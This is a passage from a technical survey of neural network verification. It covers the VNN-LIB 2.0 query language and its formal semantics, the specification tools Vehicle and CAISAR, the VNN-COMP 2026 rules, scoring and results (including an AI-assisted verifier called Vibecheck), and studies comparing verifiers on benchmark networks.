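The type system catches several kinds of mistake before a verifier runs. It rejects X[2] in this query because the declared input has only positions 0 and 1. It also rejects a comparison between a 16-bit and a 32-bit number, even though the 16-bit number could be converted to 32 bits without loss. Even the harmless statement (<= 0.0 1.0) is invalid, because it contains no variable to determine the type of its numbers. Finally, the declaration must match the network file, so this query cannot be used with a network that has three inputs.

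But replacing ">" with ">=" in the last line gives another valid query, so type checking cannot determine which of the two the author wanted.

### The meaning of a query

The semantics turns a query and its network files into a single yes-or-no question. It starts from a candidate value for every declared input. The functions in the network theory then give the value of every declared output, and the assertions are true or false for these values. The query is satisfiable if at least one candidate makes all of them true. For a query with one network f and assertions A₁ to Aₙ, this means:

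*sat if and only if there is an X for which A₁(X, f(X)), …, Aₙ(X, f(X)) are all true.*

In the example, the candidate (1, 0) gives Y = 1. The two input assertions are true, but "1 > 1" is false. No other candidate makes every assertion true, so the answer is unsat. The definition determines which answer is right, but not how to search for it.

With this definition, developers can state and prove the kinds of correctness that version 1.0 left undefined, both for verifiers and for programs that simplify queries.

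Agda accepts a function only if the function covers every case and its types fit together, so the authors cannot add a construct to the grammar and forget to give it a meaning. Roy and colleagues say that the formalization rules out ambiguities that are hard to spot in a written specification. Outsiders can repeat the check because VNNLIB (2026) archived version 1.1.0 of the code with its software environment, and the code depends only on Agda's standard library.

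The check covers the definition but not the text around it. The paper's grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names, yet one of its examples uses the network name "f-copy". A parser that followed the grammar strictly would reject that example.

### Why declarations do not name a file

The name "toy" in the query is a placeholder that the user links to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. The names "toy", X and Y don't have to match any names in that file, and the declaration doesn't restrict the number or kind of layers.

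Roy and colleagues give a theoretical and a practical reason for this. The theoretical reason is that a query should constrain the function a network computes, not how a file stores it. The practical reason is that storage details often change. A developer who exports a network again with a newer converter may get different node names or merged layers. The old query still works as long as the inputs and outputs keep their types, shapes and order.

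The separation also lets users apply one query to many networks. Ladner and colleagues list 45 networks and ten properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, so ten specifications produce 186 instances.

A query can still be valid after a network is re-exported, but someone has to run the verifier again because the new file may compute a slightly different function. Because the query doesn't identify a network, a published result also needs a separate record of which file the verifier used. A file name is a weak record, since the contents can change under the same name. A hash, a short code computed from the contents, is better because almost any change to the file produces a different code.

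### Several inputs, hidden values and several networks

A declaration can list any number of inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues show a network that takes an image and ten numbers describing it, and returns the position of an object and its probable class. The verifier matches declared inputs to those in the file by order. If a new export reverses the order, the type check detects the mismatch between an image and a list of ten numbers. It would not detect the reversal if the network took two images of the same size, such as left and right camera views.

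Authors can also refer to values inside a network. If the two neurons of the example have the output name "relu_out" in the ONNX file, this query asks whether both can be positive at once:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (> H[0] 0.0) (> H[1] 0.0)))
```

The answer is unsat, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 are never both positive. Queries don't depend on file details except when they refer to hidden values. The name in quotation marks is the node's name in the ONNX file, so an export that renames the node breaks the query.

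The largest gain in expressive power comes from declaring several networks. Suppose an engineer expects y never to fall when x1 rises and x2 stays the same. This property, called monotonicity, compares two runs of the same network:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network toy_copy
  (equal-to toy)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
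(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= V[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

X and Y belong to the first run, and V and W belong to the second. The last three assertions require the second run to have an x1 at least as large as the first run's, the same x2 and a smaller output. The answer is sat. With X = (0, 1) and V = (1, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0, so the network isn't monotonic. In version 1.0, the engineer would have had to merge two copies of the network into one file first.

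The "equal-to" line means that both names refer to the same model file. Two different files that compute the same function do not qualify. The related "isomorphic-to" statement covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. With either statement, the verifier can apply results from one network, such as the bounds on a neuron, to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification drastically more efficient, but their paper contains no measurements.

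The strict type rules limit one intended use of the language, comparing a network with a compressed version of itself. Isomorphic networks may have different number types, so a query can declare a 32-bit network alongside a 16-bit version of it. But no assertion can compare a 32-bit output with a 16-bit one. Users have to either choose a compressed network that keeps 32-bit inputs and outputs or treat all numbers as real, which hides the rounding that compression introduces.

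The new language also makes some of the altered networks in older benchmarks unnecessary. LinearizeNN needed extra layers because its permitted output depends on the input. In 2.0 an author can write such a condition directly, as in (> Y[0] (+ X[0] X[1])). But the only arithmetic operations in the grammar are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines and cosines of the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf still have to be part of the network.

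### Real-valued queries

Under the definition so far, a query about float32 numbers concerns the network as a computer runs it, rounding included. Many verifiers analyze a function on real numbers instead. A small network shows how the two can differ. Let x lie between 1 and 2, and let

y = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

With real numbers, y equals x, so a query for y < 0.5 is unsat. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x = 1 gives a sum of 16,777,217, which cannot be represented exactly and rounds to 16,777,216. This makes y = 0, so the query is sat.

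Roy and colleagues compromised on rounding by including a special type called "real" in the standard. They considered it as undesirable to rule that tools which ignore rounding do not comply as to ignore the problem. A query author who declares every input and output as "real" explicitly permits verifiers to ignore rounding, and accepts that an unsat answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. The query in the first section used this type. Replacing "real" with "float32" in its two declarations withdraws the permission.

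The network theory makes this a small change mathematically. Roy and colleagues take an existing theory, replace its number types with the single type "real", and replace each network's function with its counterpart on real numbers. The grammar, the type rules and the definition of a query's meaning then apply as before. A query cannot mix "real" and "float32".

The argument for this compromise is that verifiers that reason about real numbers can take part immediately, and their developers can move towards floating-point verification later. If the standard had excluded these verifiers, their developers would have had little reason to leave version 1.0, where the same assumption was implicit. The risk is that everyone will write "real" by default, without thinking. Readers can see from the label which claim a verifier has proved, but that claim may still be false of the deployed network.

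### Shared parsers and a standard command line

Incompatible parsers were a main cause of trouble with version 1.0, so version 2.0 comes with working ones. Daggitt announced libraries for C++, Python and Julia that read a query and check its types, and Ladner and colleagues also list one for OCaml. In Daggitt's tests, the new parsers were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

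VNN-LIB's Python package can also convert a query to the simpler form that earlier competitions used, so a team can accept the new files without rewriting the core of its verifier. Package version 1.0 reads VNN-LIB 2.0 and package version 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0, so "vnnlib 1.0" in a paper, without further detail, could mean either version of the language.

An error in a shared parser, like one in DNNV's shared steps, would affect many tools at once. Roy and colleagues describe the C++ library as compliant with their grammar and type system, but they do not prove that its code matches the Agda definition.

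The standard also specifies the commands for starting a verifier and for listing the features it supports. Few tools can handle the whole language, so a verifier may report, for example, that it accepts only queries about a single network. Its developers can then adopt 2.0 without implementing every new feature. The standard describes such subsets by defining named "logics", an idea from SMT-LIB.

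The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports. Its scripts install each registered verifier, run the "supports" command, store the output and delete the verifier. Users can then search for tools that support features such as polynomial arithmetic and convolutions. The database keeps a separate directory with an installation script for each release, which helps anyone who wants to repeat an old run. Because the reports come from the verifiers themselves, a listed feature may still contain bugs.

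### Writing a property once: Vehicle and CAISAR

Few people should have to write VNN-LIB by hand. Higher-level languages let a user state the property in readable form and have a compiler generate the queries. DNNV served the same goal by translating properties into each tool's own format, but with a common query language, a compiler needs only one output format for many tools.

In Vehicle, the claim about the two-neuron network looks like this:

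```
@network
toy : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x .
  (x ! 0 >= 0 and x ! 0 <= 1 and x ! 1 >= 0 and x ! 1 <= 1)
    => toy x ! 0 <= 1
```

Here "x ! 0" means the first element of x. The user states that the output is at most 1, and the compiler does the negation, which people often get wrong. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that one property may require many queries. So the compiler also writes a plan for combining their answers into a verdict on the original property.

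Vehicle addresses two of the gaps that a bare query leaves in the record. Users supply images, labels and the permitted change ε as named inputs, so a reader of the specification can see where the numbers in the queries came from. Vehicle can also store the queries, the results and the hashes of the specification, networks and datasets in a folder. A "validate" command later recomputes the hashes of the networks and datasets, and reports an error if any file has been changed or renamed. The manual's list of stored items does not include the verifier's version, which a second team would also need.

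The goal of writing a property once and using it with many tools is only partly met. Vehicle can write queries for the verifier Marabou or in VNN-LIB, but Marabou is the only verifier it can run directly. Vehicle rejects properties that multiply two variable inputs or that nest "for every" and "there exists" within each other. It also accepts only networks with one input and one output tensor, so its users cannot yet use some of the main additions in VNN-LIB 2.0.

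CAISAR, which builds on the program verification platform Why3, works with more verifiers. According to its release notes (CAISAR, 2024), it gained support for nnenum, α,β-CROWN and the VNN-LIB format in 2023, along with a translation from ONNX to SMT-LIB. CAISAR 2.0, released in June 2024, can check properties of several networks by generating a single ONNX file that contains the networks and parts of the specification. VNN-LIB 2.0, which came out later, offers a way to avoid this merging through multiple declarations. Tools also lag behind ONNX. According to the notes, CAISAR supported operator set 13 in 2024, although ONNX had already reached set 18 the year before.

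Both languages help with the mismatch between the terms people think in and the numbers a network receives. An engineer states an ACAS Xu property in physical units of distance and angle, but the network takes rescaled values. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this mismatch the "embedding gap" in the title of their 2025 paper on Vehicle. The ACAS Xu example in CAISAR 2.0 includes the rescaling as explicit functions that a reviewer can check.

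A compiler can also contain errors. Roy and colleagues suggest that developers could use the Agda library to prove such compilers correct.

### Adoption in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 took place seven months after the release. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track had 2.0 queries, which shows that benchmark authors were willing to supply the new format. This is weaker evidence that verifiers had adopted it, because they could use the 1.0 versions instead.

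The extended track is a better test because four of its six benchmarks, with 50 instances each, were available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, so verifiers could not fall back to version 1.0 on them. Judging by their names, these benchmarks came only in 2.0 because they involve nonlinear conditions for cruise control, isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, monotonic ACAS Xu networks, and a network with several kinds of input.

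Four tools must have solved some of the instances that existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0, because each scored more than 200 points. A tool could earn at most 100 points per benchmark, and only two benchmarks had a 1.0 version. The four tools were α,β-CROWN (600 points), Vibecheck (574), PyRAT (478) and NNV (271). CORA also earned points, and its developers list the isomorphic and monotonic benchmarks among those they entered.

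These four benchmarks contained 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, so most of the evidence about verifiers still concerns properties that version 1.0 could express. The organizers did not use the standard command line, but they plan to adopt it next year and to move entirely to VNN-LIB 2.0. Users have proposed extensions, including network derivatives and a common format for proof certificates.

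### What ONNX still leaves undefined

The largest remaining gap is the meaning of ONNX operators, which VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves to the network theory. Two verifiers can therefore interpret an operator differently and both comply with the standard.

A working group formed in 2024 is developing SONNX, a safety-related profile of ONNX with a formal semantics for a subset of the operators. Roy and colleagues noted in 2026 that the group had not announced a release date. The main motivation comes from industries that need official certification. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) mentions the profile in connection with aircraft, whose developers must show that the onboard program computes the same function as the trained model. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, covers the limits of ONNX for certification and the group's first results.

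*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of SONNX, formally verifies a limited set of operators. It is the code for a paper submitted to a 2026 verification symposium. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes the company's part in the group, including precise definitions for operators and whole networks. If the group finishes its profile, VNN-LIB could use it to fill in the network theory for the covered operators without changing the query language.

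*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) instead defines, runs and verifies networks inside Lean, another proof assistant, so that all three share one semantics. The assumptions it lists as otherwise implicit include tensor layout, input preprocessing, and the changes that software makes to a network to speed it up, as well as the meaning of operators. A SONNX semantics would settle some of these, but not preprocessing that happens outside the ONNX file.

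### Valid queries that express the wrong requirement

A formal semantics determines what a query means, but the query may not express what its author intended. If someone types "y > 10" instead of "y > 1", the query is still valid, and its unsat answer is correct for the query as written.

In their paper on VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues illustrate version 1.0 with a query in which the lower and upper limits of each input shown are both 0.0. The upper limit was presumably meant to be larger. As printed, the query fixes those inputs at 0.0, so the verifier would not examine the range that such limits normally describe.

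Limits in the wrong order are a worse mistake. If an author requires x1 to be at least 1 and at most 0, no input qualifies, so the query is unsat for every network. Deleting the assertion about the output and running the verifier again will reveal this mistake. The answer should now be sat, because any permitted input satisfies what remains. If it is still unsat, the original result was vacuous. This test would not catch the "10" in place of "1", because that query still permits inputs. Finding that error requires someone who knows what limit the system needs.

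## Competition results: many verifiers on the same tasks

Common formats make it possible to run many verifiers on the same problems, and VNN-COMP does this every year. When developers compare their own verifier with others in a paper, they choose the problems, the machine and the settings. In the competition, the organizers run every tool on files that all teams can see and score the answers by published rules. This is the closest the field has to a controlled experiment, although some conditions still differ between tools.

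### Tasks, machines and time limits

Each competition takes about half a year. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) asked teams to propose new benchmarks by May 8, vote on benchmarks by May 29 and finish their tools' scripts by June 30. The organizers planned to present the results in Lisbon in late July, and teams did not have to attend. Ladner and colleagues report that teams ended up submitting their tools by mid-July.

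Benchmark authors set a time limit for each instance, and the limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds. The organizers did not apply the cap strictly in 2026, when the limits added up to 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 for ml4acopf. The total over all benchmarks is 147.5 hours, so repeating the whole competition for a single tool may take about six days on one machine.

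Teams supply scripts that install their tool, prepare an instance and run it. The run script takes a network file, a query file and a time limit, so the organizers can run every tool the same way. People can also use this interface without entering the competition. For example, alabsystems' verifier *ny* has a command that runs one instance under the competition's protocol. Its developers ran it on the 2025 tasks but warn that the results are not an official rank, partly because they did not save the counterexamples. Under the competition's rules, a sat answer without a counterexample counts as an error.

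Some tools take several seconds to start. The organizers measure this delay on tiny networks and adjust the time limits for it. In 2026 the delay ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a large difference on a benchmark such as safeNLP, where the limit is 20 seconds.

Each team also chooses one of three rented machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, another has 32 processors and an A10G card, and the last has 8 processors and a V100 card. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on the machine with the A10G. The other three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) ran on the machine without a graphics card.

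The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, and into a separately scored extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245.

### How the rules developed

The organizers standardized the competition in stages. According to its website, VNN-COMP originated in a 2019 workshop, a year before the first competition. The second edition, in 2021, introduced ONNX and VNN-LIB, along with a similar format for counterexamples. In *VNN-COMP 2024 Report*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) write that the 2024 edition standardized the formats, a choice of equal-cost machines, and the interface for installing and running tools, as the 2023 edition had.

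The organizers raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 and divided the benchmarks into two tracks in 2024. In 2025 they began offering teams the chance to publish a short paper in the proceedings of the host conference, following the example of SV-COMP, the competition for verifiers of ordinary software. The 2026 edition added VNN-LIB 2.0, stricter checks on counterexamples and a public copy of the evaluation platform.

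The competition has also grown. Kaulen and colleagues counted eight teams in 2025, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Eleven teams took part in 2026, and two of them entered two tools each. A tool's ranks from different years are hard to compare because the rules, tasks and competitors have all changed.

### Scoring

A verifier earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether sat or unsat, and loses 150 for each wrong one, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers score zero. There is no bonus for speed within the time limit.

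The organizers then compare each tool's points on a benchmark with those of the best tool:

*benchmark score = 100 × (points of this tool) / (points of the best tool)*

A negative benchmark score counts as zero, and a tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores. On ACAS Xu, three tools solved all 186 instances, earning 1,860 points and a score of 100. NNV solved 177 without an error and scored 95.2. ACT solved 178, but three wrong answers reduced its points from 1,780 to 1,330 and its score to 71.5.

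This normalization gives every benchmark the same weight. Without it, the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a benchmark on sentence classifiers, would carry almost a third of the weight in the regular track. The cersyve benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, has only 12. With normalization, one cersyve instance is worth 8.3 points in the overall score and one safeNLP instance about 0.1.

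A tool can also score 100 without solving every instance. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by solving 38 of 60 instances, because no other tool solved more.

Negative benchmark totals count as zero, which limits how much errors can lower a verifier's score. SobolBox answered 19 of the 21 instances of the image-generation benchmark cGAN correctly and two incorrectly, for −110 points. Agate totaled −6,050 on ACAS Xu. Both received zero for those benchmarks and kept the points they had earned on others.

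### When nobody knows the right answer

The organizers usually don't know in advance whether a property holds, so they settle disagreements between tools by checking the reported counterexample. The sat answer is correct if the counterexample is valid and wrong if it isn't, though near misses due to rounding have their own category. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, every unsat answer counts as correct.

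The penalty therefore discourages only those false unsat answers that another tool is likely to expose. Suppose that an unsat answer is wrong with probability w, and that another tool exposes a wrong one with probability e. The tool loses 150 points with probability w × e and otherwise gains 10, so its expected gain is

10 × (1 − we) − 150 × we = 10 − 160we.

Answering "unsat" gives a higher expected score than answering "unknown" if the probability that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the probability that other tools expose the error, is less than 1/16. If other tools expose every error, the tool must be more than 93.75% sure. If they expose only half, it must be more than 87.5% sure. One vision transformer benchmark excludes most instances with counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

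SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and answers unsat if these do not violate the property. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound, since the search may miss the true extreme. The organizers credited it with 204 unsat answers on the regular track, nine of them on cGAN, where no other tool had more than eight. NNV and n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results count all of these answers as "verified" alongside actual proofs, so a reader who wants to cite a verified result has to find out which method produced it.

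### The results of 2026

The table shows the regular track. "Solved" is the number of correct answers out of 3,373.

| Tool | Institution | Graphics card | Score | Solved | Sat | Unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | Yes | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook | Yes | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | CEA, Paris-Saclay | Yes | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
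| NeuralSAT | George Mason | Yes | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | Yes | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | Yes | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 |
| Bright | Kent | Yes | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt | Yes | 984.5 | 1,677 | 1,045 | 632 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | No | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |
| ACT | New South Wales | Yes | 650.3 | 1,558 | 759 | 799 |
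| nnenum | Stony Brook | No | 489.3 | 1,378 | 695 | 683 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | No | 450.8 | 559 | 355 | 204 |
| Agate | None | Yes | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

(An overview table in the competition report assigns some of the 24 regular benchmarks, including ml4acopf, to the extended track. The winning score shows that this is out of date, because a tool needs at least 24 benchmarks to score more than 2,300.)

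The two leaders solved 94% and 92% of the instances, followed by PyRAT at 79%. The same three tools led the extended track in the same order. Ladner and colleagues note that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics cards.

The tools differ much more in proving properties than in refuting them. N2v found 88% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 32% as many proofs. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool the organizers use as a baseline, found over 1,000 violations. For someone who needs proofs, the unsat column is therefore more useful than the overall rank. NeuralSAT is ahead of PyRAT in that column despite ranking lower overall.

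The overall score also rewards taking part in more benchmarks. Bright solved 57 more instances than NNV but finished two places below it. Bright was still under development and supported only certain types of ReLU network, so it took part in 11 benchmarks, with an average score of 91. NNV took part in 19 and averaged about 60. A user whose network Bright supports might prefer Bright, and can check how the two compare in the separate results for each benchmark.

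Agate scored zero because a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples made them invalid. Its developer, Shriver, has since fixed the bug. The failure matters to users, because the program gave wrong output, but researchers can conclude almost nothing from the score about how Agate's verification algorithm compares with others.

Shared tasks make progress visible in at least one case, the ACAS Xu properties. When researchers first verified these properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve every instance in about two minutes or less. The problems are the same, though faster machines account for some of the improvement.

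### Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI

The runner-up, vibecheck, was a newcomer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from instructions in ordinary language. Its main rival, α,β-CROWN, builds on a series of papers that began in 2018.

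Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers from vibecheck. Because scores are normalized, a few instances can noticeably change the gap in points. On Challenging Certified Training, vibecheck solved 33 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 38. That difference of five instances accounts for 13.2 points, a fifth of the total gap of 65.4.

The task was easier than writing a verifier from scratch because other researchers had already published most of the techniques that vibecheck combines, including linear bounds that the program adjusts to tighten them. The developers describe only one component, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, as "maybe new". Bak's knowledge of the field also helped. He worked on the older verifier nnenum, serves as a general chair of VNN-COMP, and proposed or helped propose three of the regular benchmarks.

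The competition is a good environment for a coding agent because its public repositories contain the networks, the queries, each tool's answers and the scoring scripts. An agent can change the code, run it on a known instance, compare the answer with those of other tools and try again. If an earlier tool found a valid counterexample, an unsat answer from the new program must come from a bug. Earlier unsat answers are less reliable as a reference, since they may all be wrong. In the competition report, Wehbe and Bak refer to Bak's July 2026 blog post for the development process and do not say how much they used old tasks and answers.

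An AI directed by experts produced a program that nearly matched the best verifier on these tasks. But the tasks were public while the program was being developed, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on other networks.

The extended track provides some evidence that vibecheck isn't merely fitted to old tasks. Four of its benchmarks existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0, so they cannot have been part of earlier competitions. Vibecheck's 574 points on the track include at least 374 of the 400 available on these four. But the organizers had also published these benchmarks before the teams submitted their tools. Networks kept secret until after the submission deadline would be a better test.

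### Equal cost and unequal hardware

Comparing verifiers on machines of equal cost is fair for someone who rents computers by the hour and wants the most answers for the money, but it is a poor way to compare algorithms. Vibecheck scored more than four times as many points as nnenum, a related, older verifier from the same university. However, Vibecheck had a graphics card and nnenum did not, and nnenum took part in only about half of the benchmarks. We can't tell from the scores how much of the difference is due to better methods.

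Giving every verifier the same machine would create a different bias. A verifier that cannot use a graphics card would waste most of the price of an expensive machine that has one, while a verifier designed for graphics cards would be very slow without one. The organizers let each team choose its machine, so they compare verifiers on hardware that suits them.

### Tuning for each benchmark

Many verifiers have a large number of settings, such as which bounds to compute first and when to start splitting. Their developers choose these settings for the competition and may choose different ones for each benchmark. NNV's developers say they adapt their approach to the benchmark. Shriver reduced the number of problems Agate processes at once for large models, but otherwise didn't tune it. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs on all the benchmarks without tuning.

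α,β-CROWN has a separate version of its code for the competition. Its developers ask people to use that version only to reproduce the competition's results and to use the main version for everything else. Anyone who cites the tool's first place as a reason to trust their copy should check which version it is.

Tuning may be legitimate, since an engineer with an important network would also adjust the settings. But that engineer may not have the developers' knowledge or several weeks to experiment, in which case the competition results overestimate what the engineer would achieve. NeuralSAT's fourth place suggests that a tool can do well without tuning, but it doesn't show how much worse the other tools would do without it. Measuring that would require running each tool with the same settings on every benchmark.

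As a partial safeguard, the organizers ask benchmark proposers for a program that generates instances from a random seed, so that a new seed selects, for example, different images from the same collection. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the teams fixed their settings before the final test sets became public. These measures prevent teams from fitting their settings to particular images, but teams can still fit them to a particular network. They don't help with ACAS Xu, which uses the same networks and the same ten properties every year.

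### Competitors who choose the tasks

Teams influence what the ranking measures by voting on the benchmarks. A team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool cannot load, so the regular track probably favors problems that many existing tools can handle. The extended track reduces this effect because a benchmark needs only one vote to be scored there.

Members of competing teams also proposed, or helped to propose, at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and the α,β-CROWN team was involved in seven. This could favor the kinds of network that their own methods handle best. In some cases, however, the choice of instances made a benchmark harder for α,β-CROWN. For two of its image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed instances that a basic version of its own method could prove. Challenging Certified Training, which someone else proposed, includes 18 instances on which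 α,β-CROWN had failed to reach an answer in 1,000 seconds.

Competitors also help run the event. The 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom belong to teams that entered tools, though none is on the winning team. In a small field, it would be hard to find organizers with the necessary expertise and no tool of their own. The best protection against bias is that the organizers publish each tool's results and the scoring scripts, so outsiders can recalculate the ranking.

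### Agreement between tools

If five verifiers return unsat on the same query, a bug in one of them is unlikely to explain the result. But their results are not independent, partly because the verifiers share the query and the network file.

The programs also share components. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and vibecheck all list the commercial optimizer Gurobi as a requirement, at least for some problems. N2v is a successor to NNV from the same group. An error in a shared component or idea could produce the same wrong answer in several tools.

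Developing a tool against published answers weakens the evidence further. If programmers or a coding agent keep revising a verifier until it agrees with α,β-CROWN on the public instances, its agreement on those instances is only weak evidence that α,β-CROWN was right. Agreement is more informative when the tools use different methods, share little code and were developed without access to each other's answers.

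### The organizers' plans

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems in their ideas for future competitions. They want to reduce tuning and evaluate soundness more rigorously. They will explore judging tools against the correct answer to an instance when it is known in advance, so that a false unsat could lose points even if no competitor found a counterexample.

They are also considering benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. The current scores can't be used for this because they depend on that year's best tool and number of benchmarks. Another idea is a mode in which a tool processes many instances as a batch.

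A longer-term goal is to require proofs for unsat answers. Developers now have a reason to omit them, because an unsat answer earns 10 points with or without a proof, and producing a proof takes time. Ny, the outside verifier that can run the competition's tasks, normally produces certificates for some types of network when its proof component is enabled. Its competition mode turns certificates off to solve as many instances as possible.

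## Studies of the benchmark networks and properties themselves

Competition scores depend on the tasks as much as on the tools. A benchmark that every verifier can solve, or that none can, doesn't help anyone tell good verifiers from bad ones. Researchers have studied the tasks by running verifiers on a wider range of networks and by retraining networks under common settings. The competition's results for each benchmark also provide evidence about the tasks.

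### ACAS Xu after nine years

Researchers still use the ten ACAS Xu properties from the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the practice of checking the first four properties on all 45 networks comes from a later paper by the Reluplex researchers. An early result on "the ACAS Xu properties" may therefore cover a different set of instances than the competition's 186, so a careful comparison has to treat each property separately.

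Long reuse has produced well-tested answers for those 186 instances. The three verifiers that solved all of them in 2026 found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Developers who get a different answer can be almost sure that their tool has a bug. Running times are also easy to compare. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 instances, while some of the original runs in the set took days.

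The networks are small, but the problems are not trivial. SuperSimple, the competition's deliberately basic tool, computes bounds for the whole input range without splitting it. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, and none of the first 45.

ACAS Xu cannot be used to test how a method copes with many inputs, because each network has only five. A verifier can therefore split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving all five ranges gives 32 smaller problems, whereas halving the ranges of a small color image with 3,072 values gives 2^3072. For this reason, PyRAT's developers split inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

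The 2026 results show that performance on ACAS Xu can be a misleading guide to performance on other tasks. On ACAS Xu, the verifier nnenum solved 183 instances and n2v solved 118. On 180 image-classifier instances proposed by the team behind the verifier CORA, nnenum solved 22 and n2v solved 145. The shorter time limit on the image instances (30 seconds instead of 116) and nnenum's running without a graphics card may have contributed to the difference.

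### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) asked whether one verifier is best overall. They objected that researchers often test a new method on a few benchmarks created for that purpose and compare it with other methods chosen for unclear reasons. Different researchers could then each claim to have the best method without anyone having compared those methods directly.

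The study covers 41 networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 38 for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), all from public repositories that verification researchers already used. The team checked each network's local robustness for 100 images, with a main perturbation limit of ε = 0.012. They ran eight complete verifiers, five on CPUs and three on GPUs, with up to an hour per instance. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) puts the total at about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

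König and colleagues used the tools' default settings, which competition teams can tune, to find out what results an ordinary user would get. They ran the five CPU-based tools through DNNV, the translation program described earlier. The table shows the results for ReLU networks without max-pooling, with 2,500 instances in each collection. "Only" counts the instances that no other verifier on the same type of hardware solved.

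| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST solved | MNIST only | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Processor | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | Processor | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | Processor | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | Processor | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | Processor | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | Graphics card | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | Graphics card | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
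| BaDNB | Graphics card | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

No verifier wins everywhere. Neurify solved fewer than half as many MNIST instances as VeriNet but was the best processor-based tool on CIFAR-10. The "only" column is what König and colleagues call the marginal contribution. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves, then the marginal contribution of a verifier v is

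MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

Marginal contribution can undervalue a good tool. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances but has a marginal contribution of zero, because at least one of the other two tools also solved each of them. The study therefore adds the Shapley value, which averages a verifier's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the set. When tools are scored by the number of instances solved, this divides the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solved it. α,β-CROWN has the highest Shapley value on MNIST, with credit for 966 of the 2,308 instances that the graphics-card tools solved between them.

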